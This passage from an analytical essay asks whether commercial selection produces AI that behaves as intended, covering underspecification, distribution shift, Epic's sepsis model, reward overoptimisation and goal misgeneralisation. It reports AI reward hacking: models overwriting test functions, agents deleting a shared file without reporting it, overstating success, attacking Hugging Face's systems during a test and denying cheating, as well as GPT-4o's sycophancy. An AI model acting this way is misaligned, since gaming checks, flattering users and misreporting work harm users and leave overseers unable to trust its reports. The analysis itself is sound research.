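D'Amour and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, tested whether underspecification affects the kind of network that companies use. They trained the same network on the same data several times, changing only a minor detail, usually the random seed, which is the number that determines a computer's "random" choices, such as the network's starting weights. They checked that the models did about equally well on an ordinary test. Then they gave all of them stress tests, which are sets of cases designed to reveal what a model relies on.

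Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, to name the objects in photographs. On ordinary photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The pattern was the same for 30 copies of a bigger network that had first learned from a much larger collection of images. Their standard deviation was about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was of little use in predicting which copies would do best on altered ones.

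The language experiment is closer to commercial practice because it had both a pretraining stage and a fine-tuning stage. The researchers pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. One task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. In the stress test, the grammar of each sentence determined the answer, but a model could also rely on stereotypes about who does which job. To measure this reliance, the researchers compared each model's gender associations with the real share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was 0.26 for one model and 0.51 for another. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

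A stricter test of accuracy would have done little to remove the models that relied on stereotypes. In the pronoun task, the rank correlation between accuracy and reliance on stereotypes was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The pretraining seed also mattered, so part of the difference between models existed before fine-tuning.

The team found something similar in hospital records from 703,782 patients. It trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The time of day and these tests reflect hospital routine as well as the state of a patient's kidneys. After the changes, the models performed worse and differed more from one another. When two models differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that changed in one were about different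 patients or moments from those that changed in the other.

These experiments show that the seed can matter, but the size of its effect varies a great deal. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the ResNet-50 copies averaged 25.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The copies all did about equally badly, so choosing the best seed would hardly have helped. The skin-disease and retina experiments used only ten models each. But changing seeds explores only a small part of what a pipeline could produce, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, so their method probably understates the problem.

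Later studies offer mixed evidence. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) reports three runs of a model that answers questions about videos of musical performances. The runs had almost the same loss, the error measure that training reduces, but their accuracies were 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1%. The run with the lowest training loss had the lowest accuracy. Most of the gap came from comparison questions, on which one run scored about 76% and another 100%. The runs differed on the test itself, so a developer who checked accuracy as well as loss would have caught the difference.

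Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Doctors expect that a more advanced stage never improves a patient's chances, all else being equal. Two kinds of model trained on the same data both violated this expectation, in quite different ways. The problem also affects how developers compare products. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that researchers need stronger evidence to call one medical-imaging model better than another once they account for variation between seeds.

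The best evidence against large differences between seeds comes from grammar. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared how well language models trained from three seeds handled 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.02, and nine in ten gaps were at most 0.16. Gaps tended to be larger where the models had learned the grammar less well, so perhaps seeds matter most where the training data give weak guidance.

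But agreement between seeds is not evidence that the models learned the intended rule. Fifty retrained copies of the folder assistant might all learn to delete the older file because they share the same inductive bias, even though a better rule would also have passed the tests. In a system that pursues goals, the data may fit more than one goal, which is one way that goal misgeneralisation can arise.

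### When the cases change

Two models with equal scores do no harm as long as every future case resembles the test. The trouble starts with distribution shift, a difference between the cases a company trains and tests on and those that the product later meets. Shifts come in several kinds:

- The mix of cases may change. A refund model tested mostly on clothing may later handle mostly electronics.
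- Cases with the same right answer may look different. A tumour is still a tumour in another hospital, but the laboratory there may stain its tissue samples another colour.
- A shortcut may stop working. The intended feature keeps its relation to the right answer while some other feature loses it, as the category code did. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* treats this as a special case of the previous kind.
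- The right answer to an identical case may change, for instance when a new law overrides the terms on old receipts.
- The product may change what people do. If shop staff learn that claims under certain codes always go through, they will use those codes more often, and the codes will then mean less.

The last kind of shift is awkward for commercial selection because no test on past data can include it. The behaviour the model will face does not exist until the company releases the model. A more successful product may also cause a larger shift.

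People easily confuse shift with underspecification because both show up as a good test score followed by bad results. Shift is a change in the cases, while underspecification is a lack of information in training and testing that exists from the start, even if no change ever reveals it. Shift can also do damage without underspecification. As an example of what they call a structural failure, D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors use to mark suspicious spots. A doctor's decision to mark a spot may draw on information that isn't in the photograph, so the ink improved predictions on the test, and any model with the best possible score had to use it.

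Structural failures and underspecification need different remedies. In a structural failure, the model the designers want scores worse on the existing test, so a company that selects by score will select against it. The company needs different data or a different test. With underspecification, a model that does what the designers want is already among the top scorers, and the company only needs another way to identify it.

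Retraining can help a company tell which problem it has. If copies that differ only in their random seed behave very differently after a distribution shift, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all fail in the same way, the failure may be structural, or the copies may share the same inductive bias.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's sepsis tool, whose inputs included antibiotics that doctors had already prescribed, has been publicly examined more thoroughly than most commercial models. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

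Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them timely antibiotics, and these were the patients it could have helped most.

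Much of the gap comes from differences in how sepsis was defined and how the predictions were scored, rather than from the move to a new hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

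A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital system measured how the model's accuracy varied with the timing of its predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors were already worried.

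The main fault looks structural. Treatment orders predict a diagnosis of sepsis, so a model that used them would do better on Epic's test. Random seeds had little effect, because the first version was a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum of measurements with a penalty on large weights. Such a model normally has a single best fit, so retraining it on the same data would have produced the same tool.

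Ordinary distribution shift made the tool perform even worse. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the tool did less well where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the range of AUCs in outside evaluations as 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

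Epic released a corrected version of the model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on the replacement in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new version uses an international clinical definition of sepsis, combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, and can be adjusted to each hospital's own records.

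*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The new version's AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. But its performance varied between sites. To catch 60% of cases, one health system would have to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

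The alerts in the 2026 study may also have affected which patients counted as having sepsis. The study's definition required that doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order them, which makes the patient more likely to count as a case and the alert more likely to look correct. The effect was probably small here, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model and the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new one arrived.

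This case partly supports the argument from commercial selection. The company noticed, or learned of, a serious fault and sold a much better product. But this took about four years, outside researchers did much to expose the problem, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

### When the test score is a good guide

There is more reason for optimism than these failures suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks. They measured each model's test accuracy on data like its training data, then its accuracy on shifted data, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object or satellite images from later years. Accuracy usually fell after the shift, but by an amount that test accuracy predicted. When the two accuracies were plotted against each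 other on a suitably stretched scale, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. Test accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy after the shift for satellite images, and more than 99% for several sets of everyday photographs.

Where such a line exists, a company can choose the model that will do best in new conditions by picking the one with the highest ordinary score. Training for longer or on more data moved models along the line but not off it. This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, at least for tasks like recognising objects.

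Miller and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They consider a simple task with two classes, in which a shift weakens the signal by a factor α, multiplies the noise by γ and moves the data in a random direction. For models that draw a straight boundary between the classes, they prove that

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(test accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve and stretches out differences near 100%. If α/γ is 0.7, a model scoring 90% on the test gets about 82% after the shift, and one scoring 99% gets about 95%. The approximation improves as the number of input features grows.

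The proof depends on the assumption that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the model learned. Poor light or a new camera may roughly satisfy this assumption. The retailer's new policy does not, because it changed the meaning of a feature that one of the models relied on. When an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, the line can disappear.

The relation between test accuracy and accuracy on new kinds of data can also break down without an adversary. In the Camelyon17 dataset, models look for breast cancer in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in their training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. When random noise was added to photographs, test accuracy accounted for only 44% of the variation in models' accuracy on them, compared with 93% when the noise had the same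 statistical structure as the photographs.

Models with higher test scores sometimes do worse after the data shifts. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases of this on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets, and in those cases picking the top scorer would have been a mistake. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a similar reversal by combining shortcut features with wrong labels in the training data. When few labels were wrong, models with higher test accuracy were also more accurate after the shift, but when many were wrong, they were less accurate. In the satellite-image experiment, stopping training before the network had memorised the wrong labels removed the reversal.

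Shortcuts also make methods for predicting accuracy after a shift less reliable. One method estimates accuracy from how often different models agree, because agreement usually rises and falls with accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that models which use the same shortcut agree more than their accuracy would suggest, since they make the same mistakes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared many prediction methods and found that they failed where a strong shortcut divided the data into subgroups, but not on a set of subgroups without a strong shortcut.

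These results are compatible with what D'Amour and colleagues found. A company can infer from a line fitted to thousands of models, some poor and some excellent, that a model with a much higher score will probably do better elsewhere, but the line doesn't help it choose between two models with the same score. Companies near the top of a benchmark are often choosing between such models, and anyone who trains a very large model only once never sees the others that could have had the same score.

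### Adding requirements beyond the score

If many models score equally well, a company can impose a further requirement and keep only those that meet it. D'Amour and colleagues expect this not to reduce test accuracy when underspecification is the only problem. In their kidney experiment, a model without the time of day as an input did just as well on the ordinary test. Vallon and colleagues asked clinicians which factors should only ever raise, or only ever lower, a patient's chances, and built the answers into their model without reducing its performance. But a further requirement can reduce accuracy, as it did on ordinary images for the image-and-text models in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*.

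Knowing what to require is harder. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, a model's performance on one stress test was usually a weak predictor of its performance on another, so a company cannot run a few tests and assume that the others would give similar results. Nobody will write a test for the category code without first suspecting that it matters.

The test then needs enough cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried several ways of removing shortcuts when most datasets had only two validation examples in each rare group of such cases. A model can get two examples right by luck, so scores on them were far too optimistic and sometimes led the researchers to choose the wrong settings. The retailer, with its two miscoded claims, would have the same problem.

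## When the measure differs from what was meant

When several models share the top score, a company that picks by score has some chance of picking the one its designers want. That chance disappears when the wrong behaviour scores higher. Suppose the folder assistant's developer had rewarded it for every megabyte it freed. From the first day of training, an assistant that deleted the signed contracts along with the duplicates would have scored higher than one that deleted only the duplicates.

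Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is scoring well on the stated measure in a way that the designers did not want. The unwanted behaviour scores higher than the intended behaviour during training, so stronger selection makes it more likely. In underspecification, by contrast, the two score about the same. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct throughout training, but the model pursues the wrong goal when its situation changes.

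Many writers use the term more loosely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes as an example a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia. But the problem was not in the diagnoses used to train the detector, so under this report's definitions it is a case of relying on a shortcut feature.

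### How selection finds the gap

In the best-known case, an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this. But human feedback is also a measure, and models can game it. Rogero mentions a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball and learned to hover in front of it instead, which fooled the person watching.

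A little arithmetic explains why harder selection makes things worse. The simplest way to select for a score is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that a share p of the model's answers game the measure, and that these always outscore honest answers. The chance that the program keeps a gaming answer is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

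If p is 1%, the same model has a 1% chance with one answer, about 10% with ten, 63% with a hundred and more than 99.9% with a thousand.

Reinforcement learning also changes the model. Each update makes high-scoring answers more common in the next batch, where they are rewarded again. *Steering RL training* reports an experiment in which researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for solving programming problems. The model could also get the reward by overwriting the function that tested its solutions. Nobody trained or prompted it to do this, but it learned to in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 training steps. Afterwards it cheated 79% of the time in the evaluation.

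Other researchers have found cheating harder to produce. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen models learned to cheat on these very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. This would fit both results if a single trick worked on every problem in the first experiment, as it seems to have done. Training can only reward behaviour that occurs, so a model that never finds an exploit can learn honest work even from a badly flawed measure.

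The same thing happens when people set targets for one another. Some universities, for example, have turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective in the rankings. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces this modern version to a 1996 book chapter by Keith Hoskin.

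### Few proxies are entirely safe

A proxy is a measure that stands in for what somebody really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of when optimising one could do harm. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for how to act, let J₁(π) be its true value and let J₂(π) be its value according to the proxy. The true reward and the proxy form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

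J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from π′ to π would raise the score and make the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms it cleans can raise the reward while lowering the true value. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the pair of reward and true value is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

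Even the two-room reward is safe only if the robot always makes the same choice. If it can also act at random, a robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing earns 0.1 a day on average. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day earns nothing, yet is ten times as useful. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every such mixture counts as a possible policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, and therefore useless as a guide.

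The theorem shows only that a harmful "improvement" exists somewhere, and training might never find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and note that useful unhackable pairs always exist when the list of possible policies is finite. They also cite experiments by Pan and others, in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

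*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to a company's concerns. It starts from a reference policy, which could be the model already on sale, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward as long as the system behaves like that reference. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy:

J₁(best policy by the proxy) < J₁(reference policy)

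In one of its examples, a few self-driving cars are supposed to smooth the flow of simulated traffic, and the policy that exploits the proxy produces worse traffic than ordinary human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's. The definition covers updates that leave customers worse off than before, but not those that improve a product less than their scores suggest.

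### The curve that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a developer can optimise a learned reward before the real result gets worse. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the larger model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

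At first, both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and began to fall while the proxy score kept climbing. The researchers described the gold score, R, in terms of how far the language model had moved from its starting point. They measured this distance, d, as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning respectively, they found

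R(d) = d(α − βd)

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly that gain is lost. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for instance, picking from about 150 answers would give the highest gold score, and picking from 24 million would do no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

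Larger reward models and more training comparisons both reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model did not make the problem worse, but the researchers tried only two sizes.

Two kinds of error probably explain the curve. The first is noise. If a proxy score is the true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answers are partly lucky. When quality and error follow bell curves and vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real. But this noise can't make the true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a second kind of error, which arises on answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers too long for anyone to want to read.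 This is also distribution shift, but here the training process itself causes it.

Commercial developers can partly remedy this by continuing to collect fresh ratings and train new reward models. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. The extra rounds reduce the second kind of error but not the first.

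Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the over-optimisation well. Correcting for the length of the answers didn't solve the problem.

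Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for how the amount of rating data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no real improvement and may do harm. The researchers derived this from a simple mathematical model and tested it using a 70-billion-weight reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The mathematical model accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%.

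In all these experiments, whatever the judge preferred counted as better by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second gap, between what raters choose and what they want. People may pick an answer that only appears to serve them, and collecting more ratings cannot correct a mistake that most raters make.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering is the best-documented commercial example of this second gap. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting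 flattery.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that pass separate tests could still do harm together. Suppose, using invented figures, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and that two changes each shift the total by 0.06 in favour of the flattering answer. The candid answer still wins by 0.04 with either change alone, but loses by 0.02 with both. OpenAI offered its explanation only as an early assessment.

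The updated model complimented people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please people at the expense of candour, and OpenAI explicitly discourages it in its Model Spec.

OpenAI's review missed the problem. The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and users in the small trial seemed to like the model. No release test measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company was researching related issues such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Managers weighed the favourable results against the testers' vague unease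 and chose to launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company edited the system prompt late that night and began the rollback on Monday.

In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should be a better measure, though people can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never contradicts them. The company later said it would let bad behaviour block a launch, add sycophancy tests to its release process, rely more on hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would publish the known limitations of each update. It had not announced the GPT‑4o update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

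This is poor evidence for premise 2, that the people who choose will notice faults. Every commercial signal that OpenAI consulted favoured release. The user trial was not an independent check, because it counted the same kind of rating that had probably helped cause the fault. The people in the trial could hardly have missed the flattery, since it was addressed to them, but on the whole they liked the result. Premise 1 therefore looks doubtful here as well, because customers rewarded something the designers did not intend. The only warning came from experienced staff who knew the Model Spec well, and they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

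A defender of commercial selection can reply that users exposed the fault within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, who tried the model in far more situations than any company could test. OpenAI thanked those who spoke up. On this view, users and developers together caught the fault, though only after release, and premise 5 only requires that developers can still correct a failure while it is easy to do so.

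The reply is a good one for faults of this kind. But this fault was unusually easy to notice, because the change was abrupt and people could compare the model with the one they had used a week earlier. If OpenAI had introduced the same amount of flattery over a dozen small updates, users would have had much less to compare it with. Restoring the old model also did nothing for anyone who had already acted on bad advice, and OpenAI itself said that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and risky decisions.

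### How often agents cheat

Developers can avoid rewarding flattery by rewarding results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and they have increasingly trained their models this way. But a model may pass the check without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. According to NIST, the American standards institute, developers began to encounter this problem as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development.

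Gray Swan, a start-up that tests the safety and security of AI models, published its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It counts an agent as reward hacking if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

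| Models | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The test is small, so the estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The exact order of the leading models therefore means little, but chance can't explain the gap between them and the models at the bottom.

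Even the lowest rate may be too high. If a company's agents met a thousand such temptations a day, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would mean about 8 cases of cheating a day, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's about 628. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues on similar grounds that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero. But nobody knows how many temptations an agent meets in a day, and a test designed to catch cheating contains more of them than ordinary work does.

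Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *CheatBench*, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, covers mathematical research, office work, programming and other tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on this benchmark, at 11%, which is well above its 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. The next lowest was Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek were both at 75% and Grok was at 78%. *CheatBench* (2026) warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the benchmark's designers had planted.

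Cheating also happens outside tests. Rogero cites a Transluce study of real programming sessions, which found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Cheating can also harm outsiders, which is a problem for premise 3. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

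Customers can't rely on clear instructions to prevent cheating, or on the agent's own account to reveal it. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on *CheatBench*, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps. But in a 2025 experiment by METR that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts both with the original prompt and when asked not to cheat, and in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. CyberScoop reported findings from the UK AI Security Institute that models failed to acknowledge their cheating, and that fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. This counts against premise 2, because a customer who sees only the finished work may have few other ways to detect cheating.

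### What the gap between companies implies

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not always lead to frequent cheating, since some leading models do not cheat often. In Gray Swan's test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a cheating rate of 14.1%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results suggest that companies can reduce cheating when they try, though the models differ in more than their safety training.

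More capable models don't seem bound to cheat often, either. According to CyberScoop, the UK institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspected that the tendency depends on training and alignment techniques instead. In other results that Rogero collected, cheating rose with capability in some tests and fell in another, though more capable models cheated in more sophisticated ways. Rogero's sources generally agree that making training environments harder to exploit reduces cheating. The remedy is to fix the measure, and a company with a commercial reason to fix it can make progress.

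The companies behind Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash released them anyway. Perhaps buyers did not know how often these models cheat. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". If the worst models now improve or lose customers, the market lacked information, and outside testers can help make premise 2 true. If they sell as well as before, premise 1 is weak, because buyers care more about price, speed or ability than about honest work.

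Once customers start to choose by a cheating score, developers have a reason to target that score too. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment, which helps buyers but also shows developers where their models do badly. The simplest way to lower a published rate would be to train on scenarios very like the published ones, and this might not change what an agent does elsewhere. Rogero reports that models which behave honestly on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. Customers are likely to want the most capable agents for those harder tasks. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

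## Competent pursuit of an unintended goal

A company could fix every flaw in its measures, so that cheating never raised a model's score, and still sell a model that did the wrong thing. The folder assistant received correct feedback throughout training, because every file it deleted was redundant, but it still learned the wrong rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system that received correct feedback in training competently pursues an unintended goal after its situation changes.

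This failure differs from plain incompetence. If the law firm's files had names in an unfamiliar format, the assistant might stall or delete files at random. With the contracts, it opens every folder, finds every pair of nearly identical files and removes the older one every time. It keeps all the skill it gained in training but uses it for the wrong goal. The firm would probably notice a stalled assistant within minutes, but this mistake is harder to notice because the folders look tidy.

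### When it is fair to speak of a goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formal test. It compares two explanations of a path τ, the sequence of situations a system passes through and the moves it makes. Perhaps the system is an agent, choosing moves that serve some reward R. Or perhaps it is a device, following some rule d that aims at nothing. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand (η):

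p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A system misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average, p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ).

For example, suppose a simulated mouse walks ten squares straight up a corridor to a corner. A device that moved in one of four directions at random would do this with a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. If the mouse was equally likely to be heading for any of 100 squares, the path has a probability of about one in 100 under the agent explanation, some 10,000 times higher. But the comparison depends on which devices are considered. If they include one that always moves up, with a prior weight of a half, the device explanation fits the path far better than the agent explanation.

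*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition that covers any kind of learning. A model is capable of a task if it can quickly be tuned to do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if it already does the task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour there is consistent with a different goal. The folder assistant's failure meets this definition only if a few examples from the law firm would teach it to keep signed contracts. If it had no way to tell a signed copy from an unsigned one, its failure would be one of capability.

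Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally, let alone desire anything. One objection is that behaviour alone cannot establish a goal, because any stretch of behaviour is consistent with several. Langosco and colleagues faced this problem in their best-known experiment, where an agent that seemed to be heading for the right-hand end of a level might instead have been heading for the tall wall there. Further tests suggested that it was heading for the right-hand end. They also found that the part of the network that picks the moves (the actor) and the part that estimates future reward (the critic) had learned different proxies for the real goal, which makes it hard to say what the goal of the network as a whole would be.

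The objection is sound if "goal" means something inside the network. But for judging premise 4, a weaker sense is enough, in which attributing a goal to a model means predicting what it will do in other situations. Anyone who makes such a prediction can test it on situations they didn't use to attribute the goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

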